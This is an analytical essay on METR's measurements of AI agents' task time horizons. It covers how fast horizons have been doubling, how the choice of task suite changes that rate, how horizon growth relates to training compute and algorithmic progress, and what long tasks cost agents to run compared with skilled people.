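Measured growth was faster on the new task suite because older models' horizons fell and newer models' rose. On the original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 54 times as long as that of the first GPT-4, which came out 32 months earlier, or one doubling every 5.6 months. On the new suite it was 91 times as long, or one doubling every 5.0 months. About four fifths of the extra growth comes from GPT-4's lower figure, and the rest from Claude's higher one.

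The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days because GPT-4 falls in the middle of that period. Lower estimates in the middle and higher ones at the end roughly cancel out in the slope of a straight line, though the line fits slightly less well. METR also did not retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the estimates at the start of the period did not change.

Over a few months, the choice of tasks can determine whether the trend looks fast or slow. Between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, which came out three and a half months later, the horizon slightly more than doubled on the original tasks, a pace of one doubling every 3.4 months. On the new suite it grew by half, a pace of one doubling every 6.2 months.

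METR had also moved to new testing software, but this seems to have mattered little. It ran three models on the new suite with both versions of the software, and each model's horizon changed by at most three minutes. The differences were larger on the original tasks but went in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose from 122 minutes to 164 with the new software, while Claude Opus 4.5's fell from 289 to 270. The new software can't have caused the fall in the first GPT-4's horizon, because METR tested that model on the new tasks with the old software.

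METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, since it had no strict rule for selecting them, but it considers the new suite better overall. The 131-day figure lies just inside the original suite's interval of 129 to 211 days. This offers limited reassurance, because the interval shows how far the result might move with an entirely new set of tasks, and more than two thirds of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 came from the original suite.

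### Beyond the range of the tasks

In February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. Cotra reports that the model's 50% horizon was about 12 hours, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months earlier. Those figures imply that the horizon was doubling about every two months, but Cotra did not take that rate literally, and there are good reasons not to.

From Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours, the 196-day trend predicts a horizon of 6.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The 131-day trend predicts 7.9 hours and the 89-day trend 9.6. METR's alternative curves for the same model, described earlier, gave 6.8 hours after a correction for noise in the human times and a little over 8 hours when all models shared one slope. The choice of curve therefore makes a bigger difference than the choice between the slow trend and the fast one. (The alternative curves would also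 change the figure for Claude Opus 4.5, so this comparison is rough.)

On 3 March, METR corrected a mistake that had affected its published horizons. The mistake was in the regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted curves from becoming extreme when there is little data. A more basic problem was that few tasks were left that the models still failed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the enlarged suite as already nearly saturated.

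On 8 May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because few tasks are that long. If an agent passed three more of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more, its success rate on them would rise by about ten percentage points. With METR's average slope, that could lengthen its estimated horizon by a factor of up to 1.6, which is most of a doubling.

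Adding longer tasks to a benchmark is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, another forum post, calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

For METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues used longer tasks and found a doubling time of about 3.6 months (roughly 110 days) and horizons of up to 27 hours on those with checkable answers. Newsroom America reports that models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. The new doubling time is nearly identical to the 109 days METR found on its original tasks for models released since 2024, and longer than the 89 days it found on Time Horizon 1.1. These three figures are not evidence that horizons grew faster in 2026 than in the two years before.

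The 27-hour figure is also too low for a 3.6-month doubling time if the earlier chart is the starting point. At that rate, horizons would have grown from Claude Opus 4.5's 5.3 hours to about 54 hours a year later, twice what METR measured for the best model. Growth from 5.3 to 27 hours in a year implies a doubling time of about five months. The 3.6-month figure can still be right if the newer tasks also give older models shorter horizons, or if the best current model is below the trend.

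Early in 2026, Cotra calculated that the long-run trend would bring the best horizon to somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, and she chose 24 hours as her median forecast. She soon decided that she had underestimated progress, yet the November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast. She may still have underestimated progress if the new tasks are harder than old ones that take humans the same time.

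### Was there a break in 2024?

Part of the apparent speed-up depends on the starting date. On the new suite, the first GPT-4 had a horizon of 3.5 minutes, and GPT-4o, released 14 months later, had a horizon of about 5 minutes. Over the next 18 months, up to Claude Opus 4.5, the best horizon grew 64-fold, doubling about every three months. It doubled every five months over the whole period from the first GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5. A trend that starts in 2024 begins just after a period of slow growth, so it may be steep partly because progress was catching up.

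The lull doesn't explain all of it. Two connected trend lines fit the leading models best when they meet in March 2024 for 50% horizons and in April 2024 for 80% horizons. Two connected lines always fit at least as well as one, but these still do better after a standard penalty for the extra parameters. They also do better than a smooth upward curve. However, the penalty treats the models as independent evidence, even though they all attempted the same tasks.

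There are few models, but probably enough to tell a three-month doubling time from a seven-month one. Suppose eight models come out at equal intervals over two years, their horizons double every three months, and each measurement is typically wrong by a factor of two. The estimated doubling time would then usually be between about 2.4 and 4.1 months. Random errors of that size wouldn't make a seven-month trend look like a three-month one.

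Errors that affect all the recent models in the same direction are harder to rule out, because adding models doesn't average them away. Errors in human times could be one example. ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, described earlier, made them less likely but couldn't rule them out.

METR's intervals give little help in judging whether doubling times have shortened. On the new suite, the interval for the doubling time since 2023 (107 to 161 days) falls just below the one for the whole period on the original tasks (162 to 223 days). But METR calculated these intervals by resampling tasks and runs, not models, so they don't show how much the trend depends on which models happened to come out in those years. METR published no interval for the trend since 2024.

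Uneven task difficulty may explain some of the apparent acceleration. Fithian does not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but he found that difficulty hardly rises with task length between 2 and 30 minutes, which makes gains in that range easier. The leading models crossed most of that range just when growth seems to have accelerated. From GPT-4o in May 2024 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, the horizon rose from 5 minutes to 60, doubling about every 80 days.

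The flat range can account for only part of the speed-up. Growth slowed somewhat once models had passed it, to a doubling time of about 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, when horizons were all an hour or longer. That is still much shorter than the 196 days for the whole period.

### A lasting change or a single jump

Estimates for single years are even less stable. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research estimated in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that the doubling time was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. He concluded that progress in 2025 had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, but thought the data were also consistent with a one-time bump from o3 followed by growth closer to the old pace.

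His figures seem to place the speed-up in 2025 rather than 2024, partly because he dated models by their public release. OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 but didn't release it until April 2025. Dating o3 by its announcement would move some of the growth into 2024.

Greenblatt expected doubling times of around 170 days over the following two years, but by spring 2026 he had changed his mind. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, he put the doubling time for 2025 at roughly three and a half months and wrote that Claude Opus 4.5, Codex 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had all beaten his expectations. This was almost a month shorter than his earlier estimate for 2025, which predated the rest of the year's models and METR's changes to its tasks.

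The 80% horizons give some support to the idea of a single jump. A commenter under *METR Time Horizons* thought they had stagnated after GPT-4, risen rapidly until o3, and then returned to their earlier slope. Another observed that Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon lay on a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2, despite the excitement about its 50% horizon. Noise may have inflated the recent 50% horizons, and a commenter reported that some METR staff thought so.

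But because the 50% and 80% horizons come from the same fitted curve, a slower 80% trend could mean that the 50% trend was partly noise or that agents were improving mostly on very long tasks. The November doubling time is evidence against a jump that ended with o3. If growth had returned to a doubling every six or seven months in spring 2025, METR probably would not have measured a doubling time as short as 3.6 months after another year and a half of releases.

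### Acceleration on other measures

METR's tasks could be unusual, so it helps to look for the same change elsewhere. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, did so in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) using four measures: METR's 50% horizon on a logarithmic scale, an index that combines many benchmarks, an index of maths benchmarks, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems.

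For each measure, the researchers compared eight kinds of trend, from a straight line to a hyperbola. They fitted each trend to the earlier models, checked how well it predicted the models released in the next six months, then added one more model and repeated. This test is stricter than fitting all the data at once, because a complicated curve can't do well just by matching noise in the past data.

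Three of the four measures showed strong evidence that progress had accelerated since 2023 rather than followed a straight line. For those three, fitting separate lines to reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep as other models'.

The result held when Epoch AI prepared the data in different ways, including one that filled in the days between releases so that more frequent releases wouldn't be mistaken for faster progress. But several smoothly accelerating curves also predicted well on individual measures. Epoch AI could therefore show that progress had sped up, though not exactly how fast it now is, or whether it changed pace once or has been accelerating all along. Continuous acceleration would mean superexponential growth in horizons, with a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

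WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted its results best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Developers have not focused their recent training on these conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its test could easily have missed a change.

The three measures that sped up mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The case for a faster trend since 2024 is good for that kind of work, but Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way where answers are harder to check. The three measures also cover many of the same models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated measures would be.

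Progress at Anthropic appears to have accelerated further. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives the range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

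## Horizon growth and training compute

The best models' horizons used to double every seven months and now double about every 3.6 months. That doesn't show whether a tenfold increase in compute lengthens horizons more than it once did. Developers may have added compute faster, found better algorithms, or started getting longer horizons from the same effective compute.

Whitfill and colleagues made the most direct attempt to relate horizons to compute. They published it in November 2025, before METR confirmed the faster pace with a larger task suite.

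### Compute counts twice

Their theory has two equations. In the first, the horizon *H* depends only on effective compute:

*H* = *F*(*A* × *C*)

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is the multiplier from better algorithms, and *F* can be any smooth function. The second equation describes how fast algorithms improve:

d*A*/d*t* ∝ *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*E* is experimental compute, which researchers use to try out ideas. The exponent λ sets how much running more experiments speeds up research, and β sets how quickly further gains get harder to find.

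If experimental compute grows at a constant exponential rate, the growth rate of *A* eventually settles at λ/β times that rate. If algorithms improve faster than this, further improvements become harder to find and progress slows. If they fall behind, the additional compute speeds progress up. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, at recent growth rates, half of any gap closes within months.

More compute therefore lengthens horizons in two ways, through larger training runs and through better algorithms. If a company always splits its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions, then

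growth of *H* = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

where γ is the exponent of the power law between horizon and compute. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth. If compute grew half as fast, the doubling time would go from seven months to fourteen.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the two trends using OpenAI's spending from 2018 to 2025, which they pieced together from tax filings and outside estimates. Converting dollars into operations took some guesswork about which chips OpenAI used and how efficiently. Research compute and horizons both grew roughly exponentially at nearly the same rate, so each tenfold increase in compute went with a roughly tenfold increase in horizon.

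The most contestable assumption is that only compute limits research. Under the second equation, neither better researchers nor AI systems that do research can improve algorithms faster without more experiments. This rules out software progress that feeds on itself, as Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge. They also tried a version that includes human researchers, whose numbers at OpenAI had grown 1.6-fold a year. In that version, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But the number of AI systems doing research could grow far faster than a company's staff.

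### The test on Llama and Qwen

The historical trend can't isolate the effect of compute, because algorithms were improving at the same time. Whitfill and colleagues therefore compared models within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models in a family differ in size and compute, but their developer trained them with nearly the same methods. If the theory is right, plotting horizon against compute on logarithmic axes should give a straight line for each family, and the lines should have the same slope.

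They inferred most of the horizons from benchmark scores. For Llama, they also had horizons on METR's own tasks, but they advised giving these less weight because they had measured them less carefully than METR usually does. With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation among 30 data points.

The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every Llama 3.1 model on the same text, so the ratio of data to model size fell as the models grew. The models in METR's data probably kept that ratio closer to constant. Whitfill and colleagues corrected for this by replacing each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. A single slope then explained 95% of the variation.

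They estimate that the slope, γ, is about 0.454. With algorithms held fixed, each tenfold increase in training compute therefore multiplies the horizon by 10^0.454, or about 2.8. Fogelson and colleagues' argument from text-prediction loss implies a factor of 1.4, half as large.

Some flattening remained after the correction. A curve whose slope falls as compute grows explained 97% of the variation, though it has an extra parameter. Two families are not much evidence, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive. Still, the results suggest that each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the horizon by a constant or slightly shrinking factor, and they don't support the idea that this factor grows.

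The slope also gives an estimate of algorithmic progress. A seven-month doubling time means horizons grow 3.3-fold a year. With γ at 0.454, effective compute must grow by 3.3^(1/0.454), or about 14-fold a year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, algorithmic progress must account for the remaining factor of 3.5. Whitfill and colleagues' own calculation also gives about 3.5-fold a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.9-fold to 37-fold.

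### Horizon multiple per tenfold of compute

If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, as estimated, a tenfold increase takes 18.4 months (12 / log₁₀ 4.5). With the seven-month doubling time from before 2024, the horizon doubles 2.6 times in those 18.4 months and grows about sixfold. With the 3.6-month doubling time after 2024, it doubles 5.1 times and grows about 34-fold.

The same calculation works for effective compute. The second row below uses the threefold yearly gain from algorithms that MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated, and the third uses the sixfold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

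| Measure of compute | Growth per year | Time to grow tenfold | Horizon multiple at the 7-month pace | Horizon multiple at the 3.6-month pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw training compute | × 4.5 | 18.4 months | 6.2 | 34 |
| Effective compute, algorithms × 3 | × 13.5 | 10.6 months | 2.9 | 7.7 |
| Effective compute, algorithms × 6 | × 27 | 8.4 months | 2.3 | 5.0 |

The 2.9 in the second row is close to the 2.8 from Llama and Qwen, so the trend before 2024 is about what a constant return to effective compute would produce.

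After 2024 the multiple is higher in every row if compute and algorithms kept growing at the same rates. Faster compute growth is unlikely to explain the increase. If horizon growth had stayed proportional to compute growth, as the theory requires, training compute would have had to grow about 19-fold a year (4.5 raised to the power 7/3.6).

### A one-off gain from reinforcement learning

A more likely explanation is that developers found a new way to improve models that takes little extra compute. Until 2024 they used most of their training compute for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and relatively little for reinforcement learning. Suppose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes one. Raising reinforcement learning to 10 units increases the total by only 9%, from 101 to 110. If horizons respond to the amount of reinforcement learning,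 they can grow quickly while total compute hardly changes.

This can't go on for long. The next tenfold increase, to 100 units, brings the total to 200, and the one after that brings it to 1,100. Once reinforcement learning takes a large share of the budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does. On this account, horizons get a one-time boost and then grow at roughly their old rate from a higher level.

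Loss figures that OpenAI and Anthropic released in late 2026 support the first part of the account. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 compared them with scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). The companies measured loss on different text, so losses can be compared only within each company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
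|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 was clearly better than either at predicting text but still scored 12 points below o3.

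The horizons differ even more. On METR's 228 tasks, o3's horizon was about 24 times as long as that of GPT-4o, released 11 months earlier. The old trend would have produced a threefold increase in that time. This comparison shows that pretraining alone can't account for the growth, but it doesn't measure returns to compute, because the losses don't show how much compute the reinforcement learning used.

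The speed-up that Epoch AI found was also clearest where the account predicts it, in programming and mathematics.

### Whether the boost ran out in 2026

Early in 2026, this account led to a forecast that growth would slow that year and return to seven-month doublings in 2027. Kinniment and colleagues measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months in November, which counts against the forecast. Comparing the best horizons of late 2025 and late 2026 gives a slower estimate of about five months, but even that would be only a partial slowdown.

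The boost from reinforcement learning might have faded unnoticed if something else took its place. One candidate is the faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss from early 2026, which Cotra and Denain measured. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a thread of forum posts, suggests that the loss fell faster because OpenAI, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years, solved the problem around March 2026 and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power in quick succession. The writer doesn't claim this is definitely true, only that other explanations should have to beat it.

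If that is right, growth in 2024 and 2025 came mostly from reinforcement learning, while pretraining contributed much more in 2026. Catching up on pretraining would be another one-off gain. It also seems to have raised capability less than the loss curve suggests. According to METR's analysis, as reported by 机器之心, improvement in OpenAI's scores on the capability index sped up much less than improvement in its loss. Between GPT-4o and o3, capability had risen sharply while loss stayed flat. Loss has therefore not been a reliable guide to how fast horizons grow.

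The boost may also have reached different companies at different times. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread of posts begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the speed-up that year came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models showed no change until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. If progress had sped up twice for separate reasons, it should now be four times as fast as the original trend, but each company shows only one doubling. Anthropic may have reached large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI.

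If so, the overall trend from 2024 to 2026 was steep because one company's boost began as another's was ending. Growth could still slow once no leading company has such a boost still to come.

But the timing doesn't fit perfectly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, scored 10.5 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the same pretraining loss, so Anthropic was already getting large gains from something other than pretraining months before its trend changed. METR offered a competing explanation, guessing that AI's own contribution to research accounts for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used that figure to shorten its forecasts. METR had access to internal evidence that nostalgebraist lacked, though Anthropic redacted most of what mattered.

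### Frontier models trained with less than 10²⁶ operations

All these conversions use outside estimates of training compute, and in December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that such estimates had typically been too high for its models. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. His statement that algorithms had dominated progress came with this disclosure. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, added that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expect, as reported in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

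According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Anthropic therefore hasn't hidden a large increase in compute by moving it to reinforcement learning. But a commenter there points out that "most" leaves room for exceptions. The largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and they are among the models most likely to set records. McCandlish also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, so its figures may not be typical.

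Even so, the disclosure casts doubt on the 34-fold multiple for raw compute. If the training compute of the leading models had only doubled each year, a tenfold increase would take 40 months. At the 3.6-month pace, the horizon would double 11 times in that period, for a multiple of more than 2,000. If compute had not grown at all, the multiple would be infinite. Such multiples are a very poor guide to what a company would gain by training its next model with ten times the compute, because they mostly reflect better algorithms that arrived over the same period.

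Kaplan expects the link to weaken further. He thinks that as research gets more productive, a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who similarly says that a very large part of the recent acceleration of AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

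### How fast algorithms improve

If algorithmic progress explains the speed-up, its estimated rate should be high enough to produce it. The table combines several estimates of that rate with the slope of 0.454 and training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year. The predicted yearly growth factor of the horizon is (4.5 × *a*)^0.454, where *a* is the yearly gain from algorithms, also expressed as a factor.

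The lowest estimate comes from Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models with the best public methods and the best public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains multiply to 44-fold, or about 1.9-fold a year.

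| Estimate | Yearly gain from algorithms | Predicted doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | × 1.9 | 8.5 months |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | × 3 | 7.0 months |
| Whitfill and colleagues | × 3.5 | 6.6 months |
| Ho and colleagues | × 6 | 5.6 months |
| Gain needed to match the recent pace | × 35 | 3.6 months |

The middle estimates match the trend before 2024 quite well, but none comes close to the trend since then. Even Ho and colleagues' sixfold gain would shorten the doubling time only to five and a half months.

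Either algorithms have recently improved much faster than these estimates, at least for the tasks METR uses, or each tenfold increase in effective compute now multiplies the horizon by more than it did for Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. With a sixfold gain from algorithms, the exponent would have to rise from 0.454 to about 0.70, so that a tenfold increase multiplies the horizon by 5 instead of 2.8. That would be a real increase in returns, though a one-time rise in the exponent is different from returns that keep accelerating.

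Choosing between them requires a measure of algorithmic progress that doesn't depend on horizons. Whitfill and colleagues inferred their measure from horizon growth by assuming a constant exponent. The same method applied to the period after 2024 would give a 35-fold yearly gain from algorithms and an unchanged return to effective compute, regardless of what actually happened. Efficiency measured by pretraining loss is independent of horizons, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which probably contributed most in those years.

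Several things could also explain Patel and Han's low figure. They used only public methods, relatively easy benchmarks and no reinforcement learning. They also trained with at most 10¹⁹ operations, about a ten-millionth of the amount in Anthropic's disclosure, so they would have missed much of the gain from scale-dependent methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method of this kind that doubles efficiency at 10¹⁵ operations and improves it a thousandfold at 10²⁵.

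### Why raw and effective returns diverge

Even if the exponent stays at 0.454, which keeps the return to effective compute constant, the return to raw compute can vary widely. It depends on how much algorithms improve while raw compute grows tenfold.

| Yearly growth of training compute | Yearly gain from algorithms | Yearly growth of horizon | Multiple per tenfold of effective compute | Multiple per tenfold of raw compute |
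|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 4.5 | × 3.5 | × 3.5 | 2.8 | 6.8 |
| × 4.5 | × 6 | × 4.5 | 2.8 | 9.9 |
| × 2 | × 6 | × 3.1 | 2.8 | 42 |

In the last row, horizons grow more slowly than in the other two, yet the return to raw compute looks by far the best. This is because raw compute takes more than three years to grow tenfold, and its measured return includes the improvements in algorithms over that time. If compute growth slowed in this way, a chart of horizons against raw compute would bend upward even though a given amount of effective compute achieved no more than before.

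Scale-dependent methods make it even harder to separate the effects of raw compute and algorithms. Davidson gives a hypothetical example in which a company trains its best model with 10²⁵ operations in 2025 and with 3 × 10²⁵ in 2026. The company would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the 2026 model using its 2025 methods. Effective compute therefore grew tenfold, with a factor of 3 from raw compute and a factor of 3.3 from algorithms.

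The company could also train with the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale. Suppose the result is as good as a model trained with the old methods and 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The gain from algorithms is then only 2.5-fold, which leaves a factor of 4 for the increase in scale. Both calculations are legitimate, but they give different estimates of how much of the progress came from compute. The first is suited to describing what happened, while the second is better for predicting what would happen if compute stopped growing.

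Effective compute is therefore the better measure of whether returns are accelerating, since using raw compute attributes improvements to it that it didn't cause. But an investor deciding whether to pay for a larger training run this year needs a third number, the multiple with today's algorithms held fixed. The Llama and Qwen test gives 2.8 for models from 2024. No one has published the equivalent figure for models trained with heavy reinforcement learning.

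### If compute growth slows

Whitfill and colleagues used their theory to estimate how much a slowdown in compute growth would delay longer horizons. They based the estimate on OpenAI's projection of its spending up to 2030, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Under this projection, a 50% horizon of one month arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and an 80% horizon of one month arrives seven years later than under the simple trend.

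A slowdown in compute growth delays the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon, because the 80% horizon is shorter and more of its growth has to happen during the slow period. It is about a fifth as long as the 50% horizon, which puts it 2.3 doublings behind. At seven months per doubling, it trails by 16 months, but if compute growth halved, it would trail by 33 months. The delays also grow if returns to compute are diminishing. With the flattening curve from the Llama and Qwen test, the 50% horizon reaches one week seven years late instead of two.

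Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and suggests that compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. Developers could offset that slowdown by using more chips.

But the forecast's starting point is out of date. Doubling every seven months from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one-hour horizon in February 2025 would have given a horizon of about eight hours by November 2026. Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours, on tasks that METR considers harder. The dates Whitfill and colleagues gave are therefore probably too late, even if they are right about how compute affects growth.

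The length of the delay depends on what algorithmic progress requires. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all use large amounts of it. His view supports the theory's second equation, and it means a company could keep each training run under 10²⁶ operations while its total use of compute grew quickly. A shortage of chips would then slow algorithmic progress as well. But if METR's guess about Anthropic is even roughly right, AI systems are already speeding up research in a way the equation leaves out, and the seven-year estimate of the delay is probably too high.

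## What long tasks cost to run

METR tries to measure the best an agent can do, so it lets a model keep working until more computation stops helping. Longer horizons could therefore come partly from spending more on each task. Toby Ord raised this objection in December 2025 in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* He wrote that over seven years, models had grown about 4,000-fold in size and the tokens they generated per task had increased about 100,000-fold.

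The cost of a task can rise without raising the ratio of what agents cost to what people cost for the same work. If agents could do tasks three times as long each year and the cost of a task also tripled, that ratio would stay the same. If costs rose faster than that, the horizon chart would increasingly show work that agents can do but nobody would pay them to do.

Ord therefore asks about hourly cost, which is the cost of running a model on a task at the model's 50% horizon, divided by the hours that task takes a person. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10, however quickly the agent finishes.

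Ord estimated this cost from a chart on METR's GPT-5 page that plots the horizon each model reaches against the budget for each task. He couldn't use METR's total spending, because METR often keeps a model running long after its results have levelled off. He read two points off each curve. The first is where the hourly cost is lowest. Below that point, a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and above it by less. The second is near the model's limit, where a 10% larger budget lengthens the horizon by only 1%, a threshold Ord admits is somewhat arbitrary.

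Skilled people cost about $120 an hour on the chart. These are some of the figures Ord gives for models:

| Model | Lowest hourly cost | Hourly cost near its limit |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| GPT-5 | not given | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $0.40 | not given |

GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks. Raising its budget 24-fold, from $10 to about $240 per task, lengthened its horizon less than threefold, from 45 minutes to two hours.

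Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs at both points. Ord concluded that there was "moderate evidence" that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that practical uses of agents would fall further and further behind METR's trend. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, that he had not plotted hourly cost against release date, and that METR seemed to have estimated OpenAI's prices from those of o1, an older and expensive model. The last point matters a good deal because o3 and GPT-5 are the models that make costs appear to rise.

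A more basic problem with the method is that the budget on the chart is the most an agent may spend on any one task, not what it usually spends. METR fits each horizon to tasks of all lengths, so a few expensive successes on eight-hour tasks can lengthen a two-hour horizon. Ord's calculation then divides the price of a very long task by the length of a shorter one. In METR's public data, GPT-5's successful runs on tasks of one to two hours cost a median of about $1.29, but the model needs a budget of more than $10 per task to reach a horizon in that range.

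### Cost as a share of human cost

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two reasons why agents cost more to run. An agent may be doing bigger jobs, which would also cost more if a person did them, or using more compute for a job of the same size. Only the second raises an agent's cost relative to a person's. According to the post, most progress in 2025 was probably of the first kind, with exceptions such as the systems that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but the data it uses to illustrate the distinction are invented.

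METR's data support that guess. Successful runs near each model's 50% horizon cost roughly 3% of what a person would, and this share has not risen as horizons have grown. With an agent's spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human cost, horizons since 2024 still double about every three months, almost the same pace as with no cap.

These costs are estimates based on token counts and list prices, and agents may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. Including failed runs noticeably raises the costs of o1 and o3 but hardly changes those of most other models. For METR's kind of task, I think these estimates are better evidence than Ord's chart, because they reflect what each run cost instead of its spending limit.

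David Rein gave a similar picture in an AXRP interview recorded in late September 2025. METR was limiting agents to about 8 million tokens per task, which on the longer tasks cost at most a tenth as much as a skilled person. But he expected very long tasks to become expensive as models learned to use more computation.

Agents look much less competitive on open-ended work, where there is always something left to improve. METR (2026) proposed measuring this with an "expenditure horizon", the budget above which people achieve more per dollar than an agent. METR first tested the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. It estimated very roughly that each 1% gain in speed took people 16 hours of work, or about $2,500.

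Agents could spend up to $10,000 per run on improving a version that people had already heavily optimised. Their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. GPT-5 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. Stronger models have come out since, and the test provides little evidence about people and agents working together. Still, an agent that is very cheap for tasks with a definite end can be poor value for open-ended ones.

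### Longer reasoning and falling prices

Ord had made a related argument in October 2025, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*. Inference is the computation a model uses when it runs, rather than when it is trained. Reinforcement learning can improve a model's answers at a given length of reasoning. It can also teach the model to make good use of longer reasoning, which, unlike the first effect, makes every later answer more expensive.

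To separate them, Ord compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model, with the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that he assumed it was built on. He drew a line through the reasoning model's scores at different lengths and measured how far the older model fell below it.

| Test | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer reasoning | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
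| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On the first test, the reasoning was up to 30 times as long. The questions were no bigger, so the same work cost more to run. The percentages make the split look clearer than it is, though, because training made the longer reasoning useful. The comparison also covers only one pair of models, on short questions rather than agent tasks.

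Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but doubts that the extra cost lasts. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. By December, GPT-5.2 could match that score with about 5 million. Each token cost more, but the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI estimates that overall, the cost of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of "very roughly" 5 to 10 each year.

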